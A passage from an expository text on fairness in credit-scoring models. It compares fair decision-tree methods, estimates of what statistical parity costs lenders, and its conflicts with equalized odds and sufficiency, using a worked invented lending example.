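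The penalty also protects only the attribute it measures. Their overview includes a toy table of ten bank customers, in which ethnic origin separates high earners from low earners better than sex does. Three of the five men and three of the five women are native, so splitting the customers by ethnic origin reveals nothing about sex. An algorithm that penalizes splits for revealing sex would not penalize this one, and would divide the customers into natives and non-natives.

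According to Zahid and colleagues, adding the two gains together worked better than subtracting one from the other, provided that the decisions in some of the finished leaves were then changed. Adding the gains rewards questions for separating the groups, which helps with this later step because it produces leaves that contain mostly one group. Approving a leaf whose members almost all belong to B raises B's approval rate and leaves A's almost unchanged.

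### Relabelling the leaves

Leaf relabelling keeps the tree's questions but changes some of the decisions (Ŷ) at the ends of its branches, the leaves. For each leaf, the method of Kamiran and colleagues calculates how much changing the decision would reduce the gap and how much it would reduce accuracy. It changes the leaf that reduces the gap most per unit of accuracy lost, then repeats this until the gap is small enough. On the US census data, this brought the gap to zero with what they describe as reasonably high accuracy.

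The invented tree has three leaves and so only eight possible sets of decisions.

| Leaves approved | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Gap (A minus B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (original tree) | 80% | 55% | 25 points | 76.6% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 70.6% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 67.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 61.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | −5 points | 38.2% |
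| 2 and 3 | 40% | 70% | −30 points | 32.2% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 29.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 45% | −25 points | 23.4% |

Starting from the original tree, the method would approve leaf 3, which removes the whole gap but lowers accuracy by 6 points. The lender would then approve everybody, making the tree unnecessary. Denying leaf 2 instead would widen the gap to 30 points, because that leaf contains 25% of B but only 20% of A. The only other way to get fairly close to parity without turning away the safest applicants is to approve just leaves 1 and 3. That would mean refusing applicants in leaf 2, who repay 70% of the time, while lending to those in leaf 3, who repay 40% of the time.

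Kamiran and Calders assume that a model should make about as many favourable decisions as there are good outcomes in the records, since a bank has only so much money to lend. Approving all 1,000 applicants breaks that assumption. If the hypothetical lender can make only 700 loans, it cannot reach parity by relabelling these leaves. It would have to split the leaves further or choose applicants at random within a leaf.

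### Searching for the best tree

One weakness of fixing a finished tree is that an algorithm chose its questions without accounting for the gap. Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, choose the questions and the leaf decisions together. They write the whole tree as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 if a node uses a certain feature and 0 if it does not. A solver then looks for the tree with the best combined score for accuracy and fairness, and the user sets how much fairness counts with a single parameter.

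Their measure of unfairness adds up the absolute differences between each group's rate and the overall rate for every possible decision. They call it disparate impact, in the statistical rather than the legal sense, and it is zero only under statistical parity. For the invented tree, approvals contribute |0.70 − 0.80| + |0.70 − 0.55| = 0.25 and denials contribute another 0.25, so the measure is 0.50, twice the approval gap.

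Aghaei and colleagues report that their trees lose less accuracy for the same reduction in discrimination than earlier methods, which relied on rules of thumb. However, their method takes more computing time. In *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees*, Quintanilla and Van Horebeek accept that it secures fairness without rules of thumb, but object that the demanding optimisation keeps the trees shallow, which makes them predict less well. Nor can a solver make up for a lack of good questions. If it had only the three leaves of the invented tree to work with, the most accurate solution with parity would still be to approve everyone.

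### A condition on every question

Quintanilla and Van Horebeek look for a rule that an ordinary algorithm can apply one node at a time. They prove that a tree satisfies statistical parity if the answer to each node's question is independent of G among the people who reach that node.

The proof works down from the root. Suppose 40% of all applicants belong to B, and each question splits the A and B applicants who reach it in the same proportions. B then makes up 40% of both branches after the first question, and 40% of every branch below them, down to the leaves. Each leaf therefore contains the same share of A as of B. A group's approval rate is the sum of its shares in the approved leaves, so both groups have the same rate.

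The invented tree fails at both questions because members of A more often have a healthy account and, among applicants with weak accounts, more often want a short loan.

The converse of the theorem is false, because dependence at one node can cancel dependence at another. Suppose the lender asked about guarantors instead of loan length, and 120 of A's 240 applicants with weak accounts had a guarantor, as did 200 of B's 280. If the lender approved everyone with a healthy account or a guarantor, it would approve 480 people from A and 320 from B, which is 80% of each group. The tree would satisfy parity even though the answers to both questions depend on the group, since healthy accounts are more common in A and, among applicants with weak accounts, guarantors are more common in B.

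Quintanilla and Van Horebeek's condition, that every question be independent of G where the tree asks it, is stricter than parity. A tree that meets it has equal approval rates for both groups whichever leaves the lender approves. The converse also holds: if every possible set of leaf decisions gives parity, then each leaf must contain the same share of each group, and so the tree must meet the condition. A lender uses only one set of decisions and could often get parity under a weaker condition.

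Exact independence is rare in real data, so Quintanilla and Van Horebeek relax it. At each node, their algorithm fits a small logistic regression to each feature separately, limiting the covariance between the protected attribute and a person's distance from the cut-off. It then keeps the feature whose regression makes the fewest errors. A small limit can still leave a large gap, because even zero covariance does not guarantee independence. They tested the method on data about income, reoffending, firefighters' promotions and law students, but not on credit data. Tighter limits generally brought the trees closer to parity and made them less accurate. With very tight limits, the algorithm often found no acceptable question and produced a tree with a single leaf, which gives everyone the same decision and would again have the invented lender approve all 1,000.

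### FairUDT on the German file

Zahid, Kamiran and colleagues return to changing the records, but use a tree to find which ones to change. Their algorithm, FairUDT, borrows from uplift modelling, a marketing technique that compares people who saw an advertisement with people who did not, to find the customers it affects most. FairUDT treats membership of the favoured group as the advertisement. It picks questions that make the two groups' recorded outcomes differ as much as possible within each branch, so that the leaves isolate sets of otherwise similar people whose outcomes differ greatly by group.

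It then changes labels in the leaves where the difference exceeds a threshold. If most people in the leaf have good outcomes, it relabels randomly chosen members of the disadvantaged group from bad to good. If most have bad outcomes, it relabels members of the favoured group from good to bad. A separate model, which was a logistic regression in the main experiments, is trained on the altered records and makes the credit decisions.

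On the German Credit data, with age as the protected attribute and borrowers split just above 25, the gap in approval rates between older and younger borrowers fell from 10 percentage points to 3. For the 190 younger borrowers, this reduced the shortfall from 19 approvals to about 6. Accuracy against the original outcomes stayed at 76%, only 6 points higher than approving everyone would score. Reweighing did much worse in the same comparison, with the gap growing to 22 points and accuracy dropping to 62%.

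The comparison favored FairUDT, because Zahid and colleagues selected its best threshold for each dataset but ran the competing methods with default settings. Their threshold for the German data is also odd. It limits the changes to leaves where the groups' shares of good outcomes differ by more than 82 percentage points. They let the tree grow to its full depth, and with 1,000 borrowers and 20 features, many of its leaves must be tiny. In a leaf with two older borrowers who repaid and one younger borrower who didn't, the difference is 100 points and may well be due to chance.

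Zahid and colleagues also criticise the older leaf-relabelling method, from 2010. They describe a leaf with equal proportions of both groups, in which every favoured member has a good recorded outcome and every disadvantaged member a bad one. The 2010 method counts no discrimination there, which they consider a serious fault. The criticism is fair as a point about recorded outcomes. But a decision tree gives everyone in a leaf the same decision, so a leaf with equal shares of both groups adds nothing to the approval gap, and the 2010 calculation is correct for statistical parity.

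For the invented lender, leaf relabelling would approve all 300 people in leaf 3. FairUDT's relabelling step, applied to the lender's three leaves, would change no records because A and B repay at equal rates in each leaf, so the 25-point gap would remain.

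## What equal approval rates cost in accuracy and profit

Approving everyone would close the invented tree's approval gap but lower its accuracy by 6 points. Some loss of accuracy seems unavoidable if the recorded outcomes are correct and the groups' base rates differ. A perfect predictor approves exactly the people who will repay, so it would approve each group at its base rate and violate statistical parity. Any rule that satisfies parity must therefore approve some defaulters or refuse some repayers.

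In the running example, a perfect predictor would approve 456 people from A (76%) and 250 from B (62.5%), a gap of 13.5 percentage points. Statistical parity forbids such a predictor. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to the criterion for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, arguing that a predictor that only reproduces what actually happens "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

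The argument proves less about real lenders, who cannot predict perfectly. Their loss from parity is the difference in accuracy or profit between the best rule available to them and the best one that satisfies parity. This loss can be zero even when base rates differ. If 60% of the applicants in leaf 3 repaid instead of 40%, the base rates would be 80% and 71.5%, but the most accurate rule would be to approve everyone, which satisfies parity. Parity can also cause a loss when base rates are equal, as they are in the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues.

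### The cheapest changes to a perfect predictor

Kamiran and Calders worked out the least accuracy that a perfect predictor must give up. Only two kinds of change help, which are approving a defaulter from B and refusing a repayer from A. Either one adds a single mistake, or 0.1 points of accuracy among 1,000 applicants. But one more approval raises B's rate by 1/400, or 0.25 points, while one more refusal lowers A's rate by only 1/600, or about 0.17 points. Closing the gap by one point therefore takes four changes in B or six in A. The cheaper course is always to change decisions in the smaller group, which gives

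accuracy lost = (share of the smaller group) × (gap removed).

In the running example, this is 0.4 × 13.5, or 5.4 points. The lender would approve 54 of B's defaulters, bringing B to 304 approvals, or 76%.

That lender makes 54 extra loans. If the total has to stay the same, each new approval in B requires a refusal in A. Such a pair closes the gap by about 0.42 points and costs 0.2 points of accuracy, so the formula becomes

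accuracy lost = 2 × (share of A) × (share of B) × (gap removed).

This comes to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 13.5, or about 6.5 points. The lender would exchange 32.4 people in each direction, the same number that massaging relabels, and approve 70.6% of each group.

Neither formula can give a loss of more than half the gap, so the loss is always small when the gap is small. *The Price of Diversity* (Bandi and Bertsimas, 2021) reports that parity had a low and sometimes negative price in three datasets. In one of these, which covers Taiwanese credit-card users, the outcomes of men and women differ by only 3.3 points, so even a perfect predictor would lose at most 1.65 points of accuracy. The paper also measures price as the change in averages such as the credit limit of the people a model selects, rather than as a loss of accuracy or profit.

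### Moving 60 approvals from A to B

The actual tree has a gap of 25 points, almost twice that of a perfect predictor, mainly because it also rejects the applicants in leaf 3 who would repay, most of whom are in B.

With approvals held at 700, the lender needs 0.25 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 60 exchanges to close this gap. It should first replace the least safe people it approved in A, who are in leaf 2, with the safest people it refused in B, who are all in leaf 3. Within a leaf, it has to choose at random.

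Of the 60 applicants from A who now lose their loans, 42 would have repaid and 18 would have defaulted. Of the 60 from B who now get one, 24 will repay and 36 will default. The lender therefore makes 24 fewer correct decisions in A and 12 fewer in B. Both groups now have an approval rate of 70%, but overall accuracy falls from 76.6% to 73.0%. Defaults rise from 114 to 132 of the 700 loans, or from 16.3% to 18.9%.

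Reversing decisions in the right leaf loses less accuracy than reversing them at random. A second theorem by Kamiran and Calders covers a lender that ignores scores and reverses decisions at random within each group. The loss is then the loss for a perfect predictor multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1), which for this tree gives 0.532 × 0.48 × 25, or 6.4 points. The formula assumes that the reversed decisions were as accurate as all the others. Counting the people in the tree's leaves gives a loss of 5.4 points, well above the 3.6 points lost in the careful exchange.

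Holding the total at 700 also lowers accuracy more than parity requires. The most accurate rule with parity keeps A's decisions unchanged and approves 100 more of B's applicants in leaf 3, which lowers accuracy by only 2 points, to 74.6%. The tree's refusals in leaf 3 are wrong 40% of the time, so reversing one loses little accuracy on average. A perfect predictor would lose 5.4 points to close a much smaller gap, because every decision it reversed would become an error.

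Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but few lenders would. Wattenberg and colleagues assume that a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700. With those figures, the average loan earns $200 in leaf 1, breaks even in leaf 2 and loses $300 in leaf 3.

| Rule | Approved, A and B | Accuracy | Defaults among approved loans | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 480 and 220 | 76.6% | 16.3% | $96,000 |
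| 60-for-60 exchange | 420 and 280 | 73.0% | 18.9% | $78,000 |
| Most accurate rule with parity | 480 and 320 | 74.6% | 21.8% | $66,000 |
| Most profitable rule with parity | 360 and 240 | 71.4% | 15.0% | $90,000 |
| Approve everyone | 600 and 400 | 70.6% | 29.4% | $6,000 |

All four alternatives satisfy parity exactly, but they cost the lender between 6% and 94% of its profit. The cheapest one approves only 20 more people from B. It reaches parity mainly by refusing the 120 applicants from A in leaf 2, on whom the lender was only breaking even. A figure for the cost of parity therefore means little without the lender's objective and the number of loans it can make.

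### Why each group gets its own threshold

After the exchange, the lender refuses some applicants from A with a score of 0.7 and approves some from B with a score of 0.4, so the two groups face different standards. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, writing about bail, proved that the best rule under parity generally sets a separate threshold for each group, while the best rule without the constraint applies one threshold to everybody. The same reasoning applies to loans.

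Suppose the lender approves 70% of each group. If it refused someone in B with a higher score than someone it approved in B, it could swap the two and gain without changing B's approval rate. It should therefore approve the highest-scoring 70% of each group. The cutoff score is lower in B because fewer of its members have healthy accounts. Using the same cutoff for both groups would make the approval rates unequal again. The proof assumes that no scores are tied, which is why the tree, with only three scores, also needs a lottery.

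The same reasoning shows which common approval rate is best. Raising it by one point admits six more people from A, at A's threshold, and four more from B, at B's threshold. The lender should stop when the expected gain on the six just cancels the expected loss on the four. In symbols,

0.6 × t_A + 0.4 × t_B = t,

where t is the threshold the lender would use without the constraint. For the bank that needs a repayment probability of 0.7, thresholds of 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B satisfy the equation. They produce the most profitable rule in the table, although any common approval rate from 55% to 60% would earn the same.

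*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends the theorem to decision-makers who want to close only part of the gap in approval rates. When scores are finely graded, partial parity causes a disproportionately small loss in performance. The lender first changes decisions near the threshold, where it is nearly indifferent, and later changes affect applicants about whom it is more certain. For small changes, the loss grows roughly with the square of the gap removed, so closing half the gap causes about a quarter of the loss from closing all of it. Kamiran and Calders tested this on US census data and found that changing decisions by score preserved considerably more accuracy than changing them at random.

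They nevertheless rejected separate thresholds as a practical method, because the lender would have to use the protected attribute in every decision, which may also be illegal. They treated the result as an upper limit that a method without access to G can at best approach. The training methods tried on the German Credit data mostly work without that access.

### A comparison on credit scores from 2003

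The best-known estimate of what parity costs a lender comes from Hardt and colleagues. They used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, for people recorded as Asian, black, Hispanic or white. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, 18% of people defaulted. They took this as the break-even point, so their imaginary lender profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

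They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under several criteria. Two of these use the outcome Y as well as the decision. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve repayers at the same rate in each group, and equalized odds also requires equal approval rates for defaulters.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, no fairness constraint | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
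| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Parity cost 30% of the profit, more than four times as much as equal opportunity. Among people who would not have defaulted, using one threshold for everyone made it much harder for black people to qualify than for white people, while parity made it harder for white people.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages. The scores are more than two decades old, and nobody observed actual profits. Hardt and colleagues also counted default on any account, partly because this broader measure makes the differences between the criteria easier to see. They put the chance of default on an individual new loan at only about 2%. The percentages also depend on the assumed break-even point. Each default cancels the earnings from about 4.6 good loans for their lender, compared with only 2.3 for the bank in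 the running example, so their lender loses much more by lending below the break-even point.

### Estimates from loan records

Later studies trained models on actual loan records. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, used seven datasets, ranging from the 1,000 German loans to more than 300,000 records from the lender Home Credit. They compared applicants under 25 with older ones. On each dataset they applied eight methods for making models fairer, several of them with four learning algorithms, and estimated the profit per euro lent. They assumed that a repaid loan earns about 27% and a default costs about the same on average.

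Reject option classification reduced the approval gap the most, by 75% on average, but profit fell by 31%. Among applicants whose scores fall in an uncertain band, it approves those from the disadvantaged group and refuses the others. Reweighing reduced the gap by 66% and profit by 23%. The prejudice remover, which penalises a model during training if its predictions depend on the group, reduced profit by only 4% but the gap by only 12%.

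These losses are what a lender could expect from these particular methods, but are probably larger than parity requires. Applicants under 25 made up between 2% and 20% of each dataset, so a lender could close the gap by changing a small number of decisions, all of them about young people. Reject option classification also refuses older applicants in the uncertain band, who greatly outnumber the young ones. Two of the eight methods widened the gap while lowering profit.

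Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, tested 12 methods on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank, again comparing people under 25 with older borrowers. Good outcomes were about 20 percentage points less common in the younger group, but an ordinary model approved them 59 points less often. As with the invented tree, the gap in approvals was much larger than the gap in outcomes.

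Moldovan measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of repayers approved and the share of defaulters refused. Reweighing cut the gap to 13 points and reduced balanced accuracy only from 77.6% to 76.4%. Reject option classification cut the gap to 1 point, but balanced accuracy fell to 71.4%. Most of the gap could thus be removed with little loss of accuracy, but removing the rest lowered accuracy much more, as one would expect if the doubtful decisions change first. However, the test data included only about 130 young borrowers, so the difference between a gap of 1 point and a gap of 5 could easily be chance.

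More recent evidence on the cost of parity is thin. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) also found parity generally more expensive than equal opportunity, and racial gaps more expensive to close than the gap between men and women. But every model it compared lost money, including the unconstrained one, which lost $180,000. A model that left out the protected attributes lost less, $154,000, and had smaller gaps. With interest of 10% and a loss of 70% on each default, a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment exceeds 87.5%. These results are weak evidence of what parity would cost a well-run bank, because a lender that starts with an unprofitable set of loans can gain from many kinds of changes.

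### If the recorded outcomes are biased

All these estimates compare decisions with recorded outcomes. If the records are wrong about one group, a change that makes a rule more accurate can make it look less accurate.

Suppose, contrary to the running example, that 60% of B's applicants in leaf 3 would repay, but the records wrongly list a third of those repayers as defaulters, so the recorded repayment rate is still 40%. According to the records, approving 100 more of these applicants lowers accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%. In reality, 60 of them repay and 40 default, so accuracy rises from 73.0% to 75.0%. The 60-for-60 exchange would still reduce true accuracy, to 71.8%, because it also refuses 42 people from A who would have repaid. When records are biased, parity can therefore raise true accuracy, but whether it does depends on how the lender reaches parity.

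Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness constraint lets a learning algorithm recover the best classifier. In their model, the best classifier approves the same share of both groups and is equally accurate in each, but the training data either omit some of group B's good cases or label some of them as bad.

In an example with 600 people from B, the best classifier would approve 300, of whom 200 are good cases and 100 are bad. The other 300 include 100 good cases and 200 bad ones. If only one in three good cases remains in the data, the 300 people who should be approved are reduced to about 67 good cases and 100 bad ones. An algorithm that minimises mistakes on these data will reject the whole group.

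Requiring equal opportunity can prevent this. Data on good cases is lost at random, so the best classifier still approves two thirds of those that remain in B, as it does in A. Blum and Stangl prove that the algorithm will find this classifier under this requirement, provided the labels are not too noisy and A is large enough.

Parity works under narrower conditions. In the damaged data, the best classifier approves about 167 of the 400 remaining people from B, or 42%, compared with 50% in A, so it appears to violate parity and the algorithm has to discard it. Mislabelling does not cause this problem, because it removes nobody from the data and the approval rates stay equal. A lender could also avoid this problem by comparing approval rates among all its applicants, since checking parity requires no repayment data.

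In lending, missing cases seem a more serious problem than misrecorded outcomes. Whether a borrower repaid is harder to misrecord than whether a candidate deserved a job. But a lender's records omit everyone it refused, and careless selection of cases can exaggerate group B's risk.

The reply also depends on the groups' true repayment rates. Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates and acknowledge that this may not always be realistic. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend the result to many more kinds of data and model, but they too require the most accurate classifier to be fair already. If B really does repay less often, perhaps because of past discrimination in employment, correcting the records will narrow the measured difference but not remove it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of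 Unfairness*, describe a continuing debate about the cause of the trade-off. Some researchers attribute it to real differences in qualifications, and others, including Wick and colleagues in 2019, to biased labels.

Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the labels. They measured accuracy anyway because any alternative would require guessing which labels are wrong.

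### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

The calculations for the tree also assume that the lender starts with the best rule its data allow. Real models seldom reach that point, and when they fall short, there are usually other models that are about as accurate but make different decisions. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes models that work differently internally, which may still decide every case alike, from models with the same accuracy that decide some people's cases differently. Switching models can change the approval gap only if it changes some of those decisions.

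In the running example, the tree's own three leaves offer no equally accurate alternative, but the earlier tree that asks about guarantors instead of loan length could be one. It approves 80% of each group, so the gap in approval rates is zero. If 204 of the 320 applicants with a guarantor would repay, and 70 of the 200 without one, this tree is right about 766 of the 1,000 applicants, which gives it the same 76.6% accuracy as the original.

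The bank would still object, because the new tree approves 800 loans, of which 164 default, and the bank earns $76,000 instead of $96,000. Equally accurate models can produce different profits. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes the alternative relevant to US disparate impact law as one that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact. Such a model is harder to find than one of equal accuracy.

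*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that in many cases an equally good model with less disparity exists, unless the company happens to have already found the one with the least. With some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a model with less disparity, though finding the one with the least is difficult. Developers are unlikely to find either through ordinary development, because those who look only at accuracy have no reason to prefer one equally accurate model to another.

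This argument doesn't show how much of a gap a lender could remove without losing accuracy. FairUDT's result on the German Credit data suggests that it might be a lot, and so do Moldovan's tests on the same data, where reject option classification reduced the gap from 26 points to 4 while balanced accuracy fell from 71.2% to 71.1%. But Moldovan tested on 300 borrowers, of whom fewer than 60 were young. A similar result on a large, recent set of loans would be much stronger evidence.

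Coots and colleagues give another reason to doubt that lenders start from the best rule. On the platform they audited, loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, consistent with their finding that a risk model without gender overestimates women's risk. Lending to more women might therefore have increased profit. The audit does not establish this, because the returns are averages over funded loans, and loans to women just below the cut-off might have returned less.

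### Costs after the first round of loans

A loan can change the borrower's prospects, so the applicants a lender faces next year depend partly on whom it approves today. Almost all the estimates above ignore this. Valdrighi and colleagues model a population whose scores change in response to decisions and repayments. They optimize a series of policies on the existing data, each with a different weight on fairness, and evaluate each policy on the population it produces.

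A fairer policy can then also be better for the lender. One version of the analysis minimises the burden on the worse-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate. Policies that put little weight on fairness then do worse than fairer ones if approving a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point makes that person less costly to the lender than refusing them would. Statistical parity belongs to a second version, which equalises the groups' burdens and may refuse more of the advantaged group to do so. For fairer policies to do better in this version, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss on the advantaged group. On US credit-score data, policies with small weights on fairness did worse when the lender counted only the costs of loans it made.

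The result depends on how much repayments are assumed to raise scores and defaults to lower them, which a lender would have to estimate for its own borrowers. It also depends on the lender's objective. When Valdrighi and colleagues measured the lender's loss by accuracy, some of the improvement came from borrowers becoming less creditworthy, because people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify.

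## Conflicts with other fairness criteria

The 60-for-60 exchange gave both groups a 70% approval rate. It also changed how the lender treats repayers and defaulters within each group.

| | Tree, A | Tree, B | After exchange, A | After exchange, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 80% | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Repayers approved | 89.5% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 80.8% |
| Defaulters approved | 50% | 28% | 37.5% | 52% |
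| Approved applicants who repay | 85% | 80.9% | 87.1% | 72.1% |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 40% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

Equalized odds requires that repayers have the same approval rate in both groups, and that defaulters do too. Sufficiency requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate. The tree's decisions violate both criteria, as well as statistical parity. The exchange achieves statistical parity, but a defaulter from B now has a better chance of a loan than a defaulter from A, and the repayment rates that sufficiency compares are further apart than before.

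### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Under equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, the decision Ŷ must be independent of the group G among people with the same outcome Y:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equal opportunity keeps only the equalized odds condition for y = 1, so it covers repayers and ignores defaulters. Both criteria treat repayment as the basis for a claim to a loan, so a lender may approve a larger share of a group with a higher repayment rate. A perfect predictor satisfies both. Hardt and colleagues also argue that requiring a lender to predict equally well in both groups gives it a reason to collect better data on the group it understands less.

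To see the conflict with parity, let p be a group's base rate, and let TPR and FPR be the approval rates of its repayers and its defaulters. The group's approval rate is then

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

For group A under the tree, this is 0.895 × 0.76 + 0.50 × 0.24, or 80%. If equalized odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one approval rate from the other leaves

approval gap = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

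Parity requires this product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. In the second case, its decisions carry no information about repayment. Approving everyone or choosing by lottery meets both criteria in this way.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the same condition and show it graphically. Suppose a lender approves a share q of each group. Each group's possible combinations of FPR and TPR form a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. Lines for groups with different base rates cross at a single point, where FPR and TPR both equal q, as they would if the lender approved applicants by lottery.

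The theorem was already known. Bargh and colleagues mainly add a warning to auditors who check only parity because they have no reliable outcome data. In their invented example, a bank preselects mortgage applications from experienced workers, of whom 33% would repay on time, and young workers, of whom 10% would. If the bank selects 70% of repayers and 30% of the others in both groups, it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. An auditor would find a gap of 9 points although the error rates are identical. A different rule selects 30% of each group and passes the audit, but it selects 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay on time and 26% of the young workers who would not. Bargh and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine or estimate base rates before relying on parity.

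The proof works only for an outcome with two values, as *Classification* points out. Suppose a lender distinguishes borrowers who pay on time, pay late or default, and approves 90%, 60% and 30% of them respectively in both groups. The three kinds of borrower make up 60%, 20% and 20% of one group, and 50%, 40% and 10% of the other. The lender approves 72% of each group, so parity and equalized odds both hold, even though the groups differ in repayment and the decisions are informative about it. This happens only when the differences between the groups cancel exactly.

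### Parity with equal opportunity alone

After the exchange, the lender approves 80.3% of A's repayers and 80.8% of B's, so it almost satisfies equal opportunity as well as parity. With 19 more loans, it could satisfy both exactly. It would approve all of leaf 1 in both groups and all of B's leaf 2, then draw lots to approve about 60% of A's applicants in leaf 2 and 38% of B's in leaf 3. It would then approve 71.9% of each group's applicants and 82% of each group's repayers.

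When two groups have the same approval rate and the same TPR, the lender must approve a larger share of defaulters in the group with the lower repayment rate, provided it favours repayers at all. Here it would approve 55% of B's defaulters and 40% of A's. Whether that is a defect depends on how a loan affects someone who can't repay it. If default leaves the borrower worse off, B bears more of that harm.

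Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, show that this compatibility is general. They examine seven measures, each of which equalises one quantity across groups, and count a combination as possible only if it leaves real freedom in the decisions and holds over a range of unequal base rates. Every pair of measures meets these conditions. Statistical parity can therefore coexist with equal TPRs or with equal FPRs. Equalized odds, however, requires both, and adding parity then leaves only uninformative decisions.

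### How much approximate versions allow

Few people would insist on exact equality. Suppose a lender tolerates an approval gap of up to ε and a difference between the groups of up to δ in both TPR and FPR. The same algebra then gives

|p_A − p_B| × |TPR − FPR| ≤ ε + δ,

where TPR and FPR can come from either group. The base rates in the running example differ by 13.5 points. If ε and δ are both 5 points, the lender may approve repayers at a rate up to 74 points higher than defaulters. The tree manages a difference of only 43 points in B, so this limit would hardly trouble a lender with such crude information. It becomes severe when base rates are far apart or predictions are very good.

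A lender can come close to meeting both criteria by approving leaf 1 in group A and leaves 1 and 2 in group B. This rule approves 71.1% of repayers in A and 71.2% in B, 25% of defaulters in A and 28% in B, and 60% of all applicants in A and 55% in B. The approval gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 5, and the bank that breaks even on leaf 2 loses no profit. However, the 120 applicants from A in leaf 2 lose loans that identical applicants from B receive.

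Exact equalized odds is worse for A. The most accurate rule that achieves it leaves B's decisions unchanged and brings A's TPR down to 71.2% and its FPR to 28%. One way to do this is to approve about 19 people in A's leaf 2 and refuse about 14 in its leaf 1, who are among the safest applicants. *Classification* mentions the objection that equal error rates can make predictions for one group worse than they need to be. The remaining approval gap is 0.135 × 0.432, or 5.8 points.

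So the theorem accounts for less than a quarter of the tree's 25-point gap. The rest arises because the tree approves both repayers and defaulters at higher rates in A than in B, which also violates equalized odds.

### Sufficiency

Sufficiency reverses the question. Equalized odds starts from people with the same outcome and compares decisions, while sufficiency starts from people with the same decision and compares outcomes:

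P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = b), for both decisions ŷ.

A lender would want this because an approval then means the same thing whichever group the borrower belongs to. Call the common repayment rates s₁ for approved applicants and s₀ for refused ones. Every group's base rate is then

p = (approval rate) × s₁ + (denial rate) × s₀.

If parity also holds, the right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. This time, uninformative decisions are not an exception. A lottery satisfies parity and equalized odds, but 76% of the people it approves in A repay, compared with 62.5% in B.

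When applied to scores, the criterion requires people with the same score to repay at the same rate in each group. Calibration within groups is closely related, but also requires the score to equal that repayment rate. The invented tree's scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 are calibrated in both groups. Its decisions still violate sufficiency, because the tree approves applicants in both leaf 1 and leaf 2, and A's approved applicants come more often from leaf 1.

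The proof shows only that a single variable can't satisfy both criteria when base rates differ. A lender can still keep a calibrated score and use it to make decisions that satisfy parity, as in the 60-for-60 exchange.

Calibrated scores are also common. *Classification* describes a standard model trained on US census data to predict income, without any fairness constraint. Its scores were close to calibrated for men and women and for the three largest racial groups, which is roughly what one should expect if the features reveal group membership. A lender whose model works well will therefore often already have scores that satisfy sufficiency, and those scores will violate statistical parity if base rates differ.

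Sufficiency for decisions is harder to check because it also covers refused applicants. Defrance and De Bie find that parity can coexist with equal repayment rates if only approved applicants are compared. In the running example, the lender could approve all 120 people in B's leaf 1 and half of the 360 in A's, chosen by lot. It would then approve 30% of each group, and 90% of those approved in each group would repay. Among refused applicants, however, 70% in A would have repaid, compared with 51% in B. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would find no conflict in its own records.

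### Equalized odds against sufficiency

Equalized odds and sufficiency also conflict with each other, so giving up parity does not make the remaining criteria compatible. This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a US defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

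Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three conditions can all hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The first is calibration within groups. The other two require both groups to have the same average score among positive cases and the same average score among negative cases. Both findings could therefore hardly have been favorable. The tree's scores are perfectly calibrated, but repayers average 0.81 in A and 0.70 in B, and defaulters average 0.60 in A and 0.50 in B.

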